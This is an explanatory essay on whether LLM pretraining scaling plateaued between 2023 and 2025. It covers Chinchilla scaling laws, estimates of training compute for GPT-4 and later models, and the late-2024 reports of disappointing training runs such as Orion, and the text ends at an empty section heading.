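# Whether pretraining scaling plateaued between 2023 and 2025

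## Pretraining, scaling laws and four meanings of "plateau"

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in making a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A developer collects a very large body of text and code and gradually adjusts the model until it is good at predicting how each passage continues. Around 2020, researchers found that using more computing power in pretraining produced better models, and that they could forecast the improvement with simple formulas, known as scaling laws, before paying for a training run. Companies then committed very large sums based on these forecasts.

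From late 2024, many observers said that scaling up pretraining had stopped working. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, recorded the claim that leading companies had reportedly found their latest big training runs disappointing and that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". By October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* had offered a rival account, which called the slowdown a pause and attributed it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve models. The disagreement was partly about facts and partly about the word "plateau", which people used for at least four different claims.

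Forecasts that extrapolate AI progress from growing training budgets go wrong if bigger budgets no longer produce better models. Caputo argues that rules with compute thresholds have the same weakness, because the thresholds identify the most capable models only while compute and capability rise together. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and a United States order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶.

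### From tokens to a released model

A token, the unit of text in pretraining, is a word or a small piece of one. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a dataset of about 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens (1.4 tokens per word). *The sample efficiency black hole*, a June 2026 essay, estimates that the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads about 200 million before adulthood.

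A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. During pretraining, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts each parameter slightly to raise the probability of that token. It repeats this until the text or the budget runs out.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. The model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge in learning to do so, but it will not reliably answer a question or follow an instruction. Post-training covers everything developers do to it afterwards: instruction tuning (further training on examples of requests with good replies), learning from human ratings, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever succeeded. Raschka (2026), in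 *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, roughly describes pretraining as giving the model its knowledge and post-training as letting it access that knowledge. If reinforcement learning teaches the model to write a long chain of thought before it answers, the product is a reasoning model. A non-reasoning model answers directly, but it too has gone through post-training.

The two models at the centre of the dispute, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI, were both released in February 2025 as post-trained non-reasoning models. Outsiders therefore tested only the finished products, not the base models whose quality they were arguing about. A product can seem weak because its pretraining was weak, because its post-training was hurried, or because a rival had better post-training.

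### Loss and compute

Developers judge a base model by its loss on text they kept out of the training data. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, which is 1.39 for a probability of 0.25, 0.69 for 0.5 and zero for 1. The average over all the tokens in the test text is the model's loss, which researchers also call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.97 means a perplexity of about 7.2, so the model's average uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

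No model can bring the loss down to zero, because the sentence could also have ended in "coffee". The loss that even a perfect predictor would have is the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. Nobody knows exactly how large the irreducible loss is. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the November 2026 post in which the company first published a series of losses for its base models, acknowledges this for its own test data. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because each developer has its own test text and its own way of splitting text into tokens.

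Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in the final training run. A short approximation serves for nearly every estimate in the dispute:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derive the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens thus takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, only the parameters used for that token count.

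### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss fell as a power law in parameters, training tokens and compute, as long as the other two quantities did not limit it. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, which gives a straight line when both axes are logarithmic (Weng 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*). Doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, and ten times the compute, used efficiently, multiplied it by about 0.89. The formulas set no lower limit on the loss, although Kaplan and colleagues wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

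"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended that developers with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset only 1.8 times larger. This advice turned out to be wrong, but the industry followed it, and by 2021 some models with hundreds of billions of parameters had been trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, traced part of the mistake to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers lower it towards the end of a run, which improves the loss. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for all runs and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. These losses were worse than those that runs planned to be short would have reached, which skewed the advice towards larger models. Hoffmann's team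 at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and matched the schedule to the length of the run. They found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

They tested this on a large scale. DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For about the same compute the team trained Chinchilla, a quarter of the size on more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam over many academic and professional subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. The law has gone by the name of the smaller model ever since:

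L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters predicts less accurately than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the run stops after a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. The exponents α and β set how fast the two penalties shrink as N and D grow.

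With a fixed compute budget C, a model with more parameters (N) must be trained on fewer tokens (D). Minimising the loss under that constraint gives N growing as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). The two exponents are nearly equal, so N and D both grow roughly as the square root of C, and the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often train small models on far more tokens per parameter, because small models are cheap to run.

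Hoffmann's team estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways. The third, which produced the published formula, implied some 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) explained the discrepancy. The
team, from the research organisation Epoch AI, did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Refitting the formula to these runs brought the ratio back to about 20. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as a lead author of the 2022 paper confirmed, and rounding in the printed constants had increased the error. The 2022 paper's central advice still held, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later found that it also held under a range of further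 perturbations.

### What ten times the compute buys

The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues reads:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 0.081 and the data penalty is 0.075, so the reducible loss is 0.157, on top of a floor of 1.817. If a developer multiplies the compute by ten and splits it optimally, parameters grow 3.3-fold and tokens 3.1-fold. Each penalty falls to 0.66 (10^−0.178) of its previous value, which cuts the reducible loss by a third. The total loss falls by 2.7 per cent, from 1.974 to 1.921. Repeating the step gives the following.

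| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.157 | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 228 billion | 4.3 trillion | 0.104 | 1.921 | 2.7% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 742 billion | 13 trillion | 0.069 | 1.886 | 1.8% |
| 5.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 trillion | 41 trillion | 0.046 | 1.863 | 1.2% |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one above it and yields a smaller gain, exactly as the scaling law predicts. A report that the latest tenfold increase brought less than the one before is therefore, by itself, consistent with the law. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (Dwyer, 2026) notes that power laws in general behave this way, with improvement continuing while the marginal gain shrinks. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) argues that the laws are useful because they make progress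 predictable despite those diminishing returns.

Only the reducible loss follows a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss curve bends as it nears the irreducible loss, and a reader who expects Kaplan's straight line to continue indefinitely may mistake the bend for a breakdown in scaling.

The fraction of about a third is fairly reliable, since the original 2022 constants give 30 per cent instead of 34. The floor is much less certain. Its standard error in the re-fit is 0.03, about as large as the entire gain from the second tenfold step, and the 2022 estimate was 1.69. The lower rows of the table also lie far outside the range of the experiments behind the formula. Newer formulas may do better, and *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes one called Farseer, reporting that the Chinchilla law's extrapolation error is 433 per cent higher than Farseer's. The Chinchilla law is a curve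 fitted to data, and it holds for one recipe (one architecture, one mix of text, one way of training). A better recipe shifts the whole curve, which researchers express as a single number called effective compute.

If a developer at Chinchilla's position could find no more text and put a tenfold increase in compute entirely into parameters, the formula predicts that the reducible loss would still fall by 29 per cent, not much less than the 34 per cent from a balanced split. After a second tenfold increase, the total reduction would be 42 per cent, against 56 per cent for the balanced split, because the data penalty would stay at 0.075. The loss would then flatten well above the irreducible floor while still following the formula.

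### Why loss and test scores part ways

Gopher and Chinchilla suggest that a fall in loss of two or three per cent can matter. The re-fitted formula gives losses of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, a difference of only 1.3 per cent, but Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. However, the relationship between loss and MMLU score is not fixed, and several things can change one without the other.

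The simplest kind of plateau is the ceiling on benchmark scores. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, mostly report the percentage of questions a model gets right. If the first model scores 50 per cent and each successive model makes 30 per cent fewer errors than the last, the scores run 50, 65, 75.5, 82.9 and 88, with gains of 15 points, then 10.5, 7.4 and 5.1. Plotted, these scores look much like a plateau, even though each model reduced errors by the same proportion. This was a practical problem during the dispute because, according to OpenAI, the benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around GPT-4. Very hard tests can cause the opposite distortion, with scores staying near zero through several generations of models and then jumping.

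Loss is also an average over many kinds of text, and more compute does not improve them all at the same rate. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) compared models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP and found that the effects of scaling differed across domains of knowledge and varieties of English. Those models are tiny by 2025 standards, so the particular gaps may not carry over to larger ones. Still, a user who cares only about programming may see less or more improvement than the overall loss suggests.

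Much of what people value in a released model does not show up in the loss. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not change the loss, but OpenAI says it "leads to a drastic increase in capabilities". A company can hold pretraining constant for two years and still release steadily better products. A considerably improved base model can also score lower on benchmarks than a smaller rival model with stronger post-training.

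### Four claims under one word

In the strictest sense, a plateau would be a *scaling-law failure*, meaning that loss no longer falls with compute as the formula predicts. To show this, a developer would train a series of models on one recipe, fit the curve to the smaller ones, and show that the largest model's loss on the same held-out text is well above the curve. MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* describes a project that fitted over 1,000 scaling laws and concluded that a prediction error of about 4 per cent is close to the best one can expect. In the table above, ten times the compute lowers loss by less than that. A company extrapolating from its own runs on a single recipe can presumably do better, but one disappointing run would prove little unless the miss was large or other runs missed in the same direction. The developer would also have to rule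 out bugs and a shortage of fresh text, since Hoffmann's team assumed an unlimited supply. Outsiders can hardly ever make this check. Even OpenAI's 2026 chart plots loss against dates, and Raschka said he would still love to see it plotted against training FLOP.

*Falling benchmark gains* is the claim that each tenfold increase in compute adds less to test scores, or to usefulness, than earlier ones did. Most people who tried GPT-4.5 and were unimpressed were in effect making this claim. Good evidence for it would come from comparing models with similar post-training and at least roughly known compute, on tests where none of them scores near the top or bottom. The claim can be true even if the scaling law holds exactly. According to *thoughts on toby ords ai scaling series*, a LessWrong post, the philosopher Toby Ord goes further and sees the laws themselves as bad news, because they imply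 returns that diminish so steeply that progress will soon stall unless something else sustains it.

Someone who runs a company may care more about whether pretraining has become *poor value for money*, meaning that it still helps but the same gain costs less by another route, such as more reinforcement learning or more thinking time per answer. Testing this would require comparing what an extra million dollars achieves in pretraining and elsewhere, including the cost of serving the model, because a bigger model costs more each time it is used. Companies do not publish such accounts, so outsiders infer them from what the companies build. The inference is shaky, but a developer that withdraws a large model and promotes a smaller one has revealed something about its costs. This claim also depends on the alternatives available at the time. A cheap new post-training method can suddenly make pretraining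 poor value, and pretraining can become the better buy again once the easy gains from that method are gone.

The last claim, a *pause in compute growth*, is about what companies did. If they stopped increasing pretraining compute for a time, gains from pretraining would slow even if every scaling law still held. Estimates of the training compute used for successive models can support or refute this claim. Transformer cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. A flat stretch in such estimates would not show why growth paused, however. Companies may have lacked chips, or they may have had private evidence that more compute was poor value or even that a scaling law had failed. The most telling evidence would be whether models improved as predicted once a company resumed increasing compute.

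## GPT-4 and two years of similar training budgets, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and it was far better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists MMLU scores of 86.4 per cent for GPT-4 and 70.0 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 placed in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had placed in the bottom tenth. OpenAI attributed the exam results mainly to pretraining, since the base model did as well as the post-trained one on the multiple-choice questions.

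GPT-4 also took much more compute to train than earlier models. The usual estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about eight times as much as Google's PaLM and 67 times as much as GPT-3. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for PaLM and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3.

Another step of this size seemed likely to follow soon. In July 2023, Patel and Wong predicted in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* that within a few years several companies would train models on supercomputers worth over $100 billion, because scaling up had "consistently delivered better results". Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the historical growth of training compute at 4.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest models at the end of 2024 would have used about 14 times GPT-4's compute. No model released in 2023 or 2024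 is known to have come close to that.

### Estimating GPT-4's compute from a leak

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. The figures in circulation come from a leak. Patel and Wong described the model to paying subscribers of their newsletter, SemiAnalysis, and the details soon appeared on Twitter and Pastebin. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), they described a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, trained on about 13 trillion tokens for some $63 million. Each token passes through two of the model's 16 experts and the layers that all tokens share, so about 280 billion parameters are reportedly active per token.

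Outsiders can turn such details into an estimate of compute in two ways, and the blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, does both. An operation count multiplies active parameters by tokens:

6 × 280 billion parameters × 13 trillion tokens ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Anyone who used all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would get a result more than six times too high.

A hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by the length of the run, the top speed of each chip and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed that goes into training the model. OpenAI reportedly used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each capable of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for 90 days at 33 per cent utilisation:

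25,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates are probably not independent. Metaverse Imagen's *GPT-4 Tokens*, a copy of the leaked text, gives a training time of 90 to 100 days and utilisation of 32 to 36 per cent. Engineers normally calculate utilisation by dividing a run's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done at top speed. For 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, that gives 36 per cent over 90 days and 32 per cent over 100 days, exactly the two ends of the leaked range. Whoever supplied the utilisation figure therefore probably derived it from the parameters and tokens, in which case the hardware estimate just reproduces the operation count calculated from them.

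A fairer check uses a utilisation figure from another source. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical of large runs. With the leaked chip count and training time, that range yields 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the estimate holds up if the leak was right about the hardware. Epoch AI still classes its GPT-4 figure as speculative because it depends on second-hand reports.

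### How far off these estimates can be

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to test the methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the operation count gives the same total. An outsider working from the hardware could easily have overshot by half by assuming that the run used Meta's whole cluster of 24,000 H100s, Nvidia's successor to the A100. The run used at most 16,000 of them. Breakdowns also reduced the time spent training. Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and another 72 from their memory.

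Utilisation is a smaller concern. Llama's utilisation was 38 to 43 per cent, and the online post *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* finds that utilisation varied less than twofold across large runs over six years. The number format can matter as much, because an H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

Compute estimates based on cost are less precise. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts into a range from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold spread. The uncertainty comes partly from the price of an hour on a chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that cloud rental rates give costs about twice as high, on average, as a detailed estimate of what developers pay. Estimates also differ in which expenses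 they include. *Report on frontier model training* starts from leaks about OpenAI's spending on compute and data for all of 2022 and puts GPT-4's cost at half a billion dollars, eight times the leaked figure.

### The models that followed

The table takes its compute figures from Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and sorts them by how outsiders know each figure.

| Model | Announced | Compute (FLOP) | Relative to GPT-4 | Basis |
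|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 | Estimated from leaked hardware details |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 | Disclosed |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 | Partly estimated from hardware, partly inferred from scores |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Inferred from scores |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.8 | Inferred from scores |
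| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Inferred from scores |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 | Inferred from scores |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | Disclosed |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 | Estimated from hardware and company statements |

No model here used more than three times GPT-4's training compute, and several used less than GPT-4 did. But four of the nine compute figures for later models, including those for the best models of 2024, are estimated entirely from benchmark scores.

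To infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores, Epoch AI first fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark, relating compute to score in models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute typical of the model's score and takes the median across benchmarks. Epoch AI tested the method by hiding known compute values and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high.

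Using the method to test whether more compute still improves scores is also circular, because the method assumes that it does. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and got scores typical of 5 × 10²⁵, the method would give an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵, and the disappointing run would look like an ordinary smaller one. Epoch AI tells users to leave inferred values out of any comparison of compute with benchmarks. For GPT-4.5, the estimate from scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while even the low ends of Epoch AI's ranges for its cluster and training time imply about twice that at 40 per cent utilisation.

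The same problem affects the claim that compute stayed flat. If GPT-4o had secretly taken ten times GPT-4's compute and gained little from it, its row in the table would look much the same. The case for a pause therefore has to rest on the other rows and on separate evidence about the closed models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts to around twice GPT-4's compute. There is no comparable statement about GPT-4o, so the only separate evidence is its price and speed.

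Disclosure has not improved since. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 models and found compute estimates for all 35 open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) but none for 19 of the 27 closed ones. Costa warns against treating the gaps as random, because disclosure depends on the developer and the period.

### What prices and speed reveal about size

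Several leading models of 2024 were probably much smaller than GPT-4. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, inferred this from their prices and speeds in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024). To generate a token, a chip has to read all the active parameters from memory, so a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. A million output tokens cost $60 with the original GPT-4, $30 with GPT-4 Turbo and $10 with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. GPT-4o also produced 100 to 150 tokens a second, compared with at most about 55 for GPT-4 Turbo.

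Erdil used these numbers to model the cost of serving GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on newer chips. He concluded that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters, roughly an eighth as many as GPT-4, and that this estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. His guess of 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is weaker because it depends on Anthropic charging a substantial markup. Without one, a very well-optimised system might have broken even serving the original GPT-4 at Sonnet's price and speed.

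A smaller model can use as much training compute as a larger one if the developer trains it on more text. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 1.8 trillion tokens and the same size of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, which took about eight times as much compute. The surge in users after 2022 gave developers more reason to train smaller models on more text.

This raises a doubt about the GPT-4o row in the table. If all 200 billion parameters were active, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would mean training on about 32 trillion tokens, twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B was trained on. A mixture-of-experts model would need even more tokens to use the same compute. That isn't impossible, and both estimates are rough, but GPT-4o may well have reached its scores with better training methods and less compute than the table lists.

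Users therefore saw the best models improve little while prices fell sharply. GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, for about a year, far longer than any model since, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In July 2024 the programmer Simon Willison, in *Smaller, Cheaper, Faster, Sober*, shared an observation he credited to Drew Breunig that the best models were all converging on GPT-4's level while competing on speed and price. Epoch AI calculated that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about fortyfold a year.

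### Erdil's reasons for the lull

In an essay for Epoch AI in early 2025, Erdil argued that progress since GPT-4 had felt slow mostly because compute had hardly grown. He gave several reasons why companies might limit that growth even if scaling worked well.

He put the most weight on waiting for better algorithms. Training recipes keep improving, so the same compute will produce a better model next year than it does now. On a high estimate, algorithmic efficiency doubles every five months, so a tenfold improvement takes about 17 months. A company that waited that long could get the benefit of a tenfold scale-up without paying for one. In the meantime, it could use its chips to serve customers, run experiments and train small models to match large ones (distillation).

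This depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8 to 5.3 times a year, and at the low end the wait would be nearly four years. Waiting also can't explain the timing by itself, because recipes were already improving before GPT-4, when companies did scale up. By 2023, however, companies had more paying customers, which made the other uses of the chips more valuable.

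Erdil's second reason is that each tenfold step needs new engineering work on hardware and software, and he says failed runs are not uncommon along the way. According to the leaked account of GPT-4, its low utilisation was partly due to failures that forced restarts. Meta's log shows that the problem persisted a year later.

A cluster also costs much more than a single training run, because chips last for years and a run takes months. Erdil estimates that a company needs a cluster costing $3 billion or more to do a $300 million run. OpenAI and Anthropic had to negotiate with cloud companies, which might want to see good results before committing that much. Even xAI, which built unusually fast, needed four months to bring 100,000 H100s online.

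The hardware argument seems to me the strongest of these, because anyone can check it with Meta's figures.

At the speed of Llama's 16,384 GPUs, a run with ten times GPT-4's compute would have taken just over a year, compared with 90 to 100 days for GPT-4's own run. On 100,000 H100s it would have taken about two months, but clusters of that size only appeared in 2024. Google, which trains on its own chips, may have been able to do it sooner. The constraint had eased by December 2025, when a single Microsoft site could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size every month, as Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*.

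Training compute had also stayed roughly flat for nearly two years after GPT-3, without scaling having failed. Gopher, LaMDA and Chinchilla, three prominent models from that period, each used less than twice GPT-3's compute. PaLM then used eight times as much as GPT-3, and GPT-4 used eight times as much as PaLM.

### Had companies already seen poor returns?

Some observers read the same flat budgets as a sign that companies had tried larger runs privately and found them disappointing. This is unlikely for 2023, when few companies had the hardware to finish a run ten times as large in a reasonable time, but more plausible for the second half of 2024. Epoch AI's database covers only publicly known models, so it can't be used to tell whether a company privately abandoned a large run or never tried one.

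The evidence that companies published shows no failure of scaling up to GPT-4's scale. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and, shortly after the main run began, used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on a body of internal code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the prediction as highly accurate. Meta used small runs of up to 10²² FLOP, together with its older Llama 2 models, to forecast how Llama 3.1 405B would do on a test of school science questions, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the forecast was only slightly too low. These are the companies' own accounts of one dataset and one benchmark, and neither run went beyond 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so they cannot rule out that scaling faltered in larger runs.

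Statistical work on released models points to the same conclusion but has a similar gap. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that scale was the main source of improvement among the best non-reasoning models. Its data leave out the large proprietary models in dispute, for which parameter and token counts are scarce.

Spending is harder to interpret. Companies kept ordering much bigger clusters through 2024, which would be odd if they had privately given up on scale, but they also had other reasons to buy the chips, which can serve customers or run reinforcement learning. Insiders' accounts don't resolve the question either because, as Willison pointed out, anyone in a position to know probably worked for a company whose valuation depended on the answer.

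The two readings are also closer than they first appear. Erdil's main reason for waiting is that a big run was temporarily a worse use of chips than the alternatives, which amounts to saying that pretraining had become poor value for money. A company could have reached the same conclusion from cost alone. In January 2023, SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall* estimated that training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) would cost about $300 million at one trillion parameters and $30 billion at ten trillion.

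Erdil and the pessimists mainly disagree about what a larger training run would achieve. Erdil expected the next models to use around 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and to bring an improvement at least as big as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

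## Reports of disappointing training runs and a shortage of data, late 2024

The first detailed accounts of larger runs appeared in November 2024 and were discouraging. Within about a week, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg published stories in which people at or close to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic expressed disappointment with the companies' newest models. Nearly all of them were anonymous, and they talked about test results, general impressions and costs. The Bloomberg and Reuters stories contain no loss figures, so they provide little direct evidence about whether a scaling law had failed.

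### Orion

The Information, a technology news site, published the first of these reports, about OpenAI's next large model, Orion. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) summarised it on 9 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship, according to passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*. Employees who used or tested Orion said it beat its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might be no better at coding. It might also cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models, according to another passage quoted in journalist Garrison Lovely's The Obsolete Newsletter.

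Bloomberg's story, which NDTV republished in full, followed on 13 November, the same day as MacRumors' *AI Companies Reportedly Struggling to Improve Latest Models* (2024). Two people told Bloomberg that Orion had missed OpenAI's performance target and that, as of late summer, it was doing badly on coding questions it hadn't seen in training. They did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI was still post-training the model, so they were judging an unfinished product. Two former employees later told Fortune (2025) that Orion was originally supposed to be GPT-5. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5.

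The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was hard to match. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute, which on the re-fitted Chinchilla formula removes 53 per cent of the reducible loss if the developer splits the compute optimally between model size and data. If Orion used ten times GPT-4's compute, it would remove a third of the remainder, or 16 per cent of the original amount. The second improvement would be less than a third the size of the first, even if scaling worked exactly as the formula predicts. The actual gap was probably larger, because GPT-4 also benefited from better training methods than GPT-3.

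Orion caught up with GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a newsletter summary of the reports. Modest gains after that point are to be expected, because the rest of a run adds text without adding parameters, so only the data penalty shrinks. For a model with the optimal split between parameters and text, the formula predicts that the last three-quarters of training will lower the reducible loss by only about 24 per cent. The true figure should be somewhat higher, since developers lower the learning rate towards the end.

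On 20 December, the Wall Street Journal published the fullest account of what went wrong. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* relayed the Journal's report that OpenAI had been working on Orion for more than 18 months and had done at least two large runs. Both fell short of what researchers had hoped for, according to the Journal's sources. In mid-2023 OpenAI tested a new design in a run named Arrakis, which went so slowly that a full-sized version would have been extremely expensive. The Information had given a different account of Arrakis a year earlier. According to Fortune's (2023) summary, Arrakis was meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, and OpenAI dropped it when it failed to meet expectations.

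According to the Journal, OpenAI was ready for another large run in May 2024. Once the run had started, researchers discovered that the training data were less varied than they had thought. Smaller trial runs had not revealed the problem. They had spent too much time and money to start again, so they looked for more varied data to add partway through. The Journal could not establish whether this helped. If the account is right, the run doesn't test the scaling law properly, because a curve fitted to small runs only applies to a large run if the data are equally good. The Journal's sources also said that Orion was not good enough to justify the enormous cost of keeping it running.

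### Gemini and Claude 3.5 Opus

The claims about Google were vaguer. Three people told Bloomberg that the next version of Gemini was not living up to internal expectations, but the story doesn't explain what Google had expected. One employee involved in the work told The Information that Gemini was no longer improving at the same rate as the year before. Similar rumours were already circulating. The Decoder's *Google's rumored Gemini 2.0 launch in December could support LLM stagnation thesis* had passed on a warning from insiders that the model might bring smaller gains than Google originally expected. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* adds that progress was slow even though Google was using more data and processing power. If "progress" meant test scores, that would be a claim about falling benchmark gains.

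Bloomberg's report was more specific about Anthropic. The company had released Claude 3 Opus, then its largest model, in March 2024, and over the next few months it updated its two smaller Claude models but not Opus. By October, some pages of its website no longer described Claude 3.5 Opus as "coming soon". Two people told Bloomberg that Anthropic was having trouble developing the model. One of them said the finished training run had produced a model that beat Claude 3 Opus on evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and what it cost to build and run.

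This is the only one of the three cases in which a source explicitly weighed scores against size and cost. Without the scores or compute figures, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the model fell below a fitted trend or wasn't worth its cost. An Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had removed the wording because it had decided to show only available models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* mentions a rumour that Anthropic had stopped work on 3.5 Opus. Amodei said in an interview that Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he wouldn't give a date.

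### The public replies

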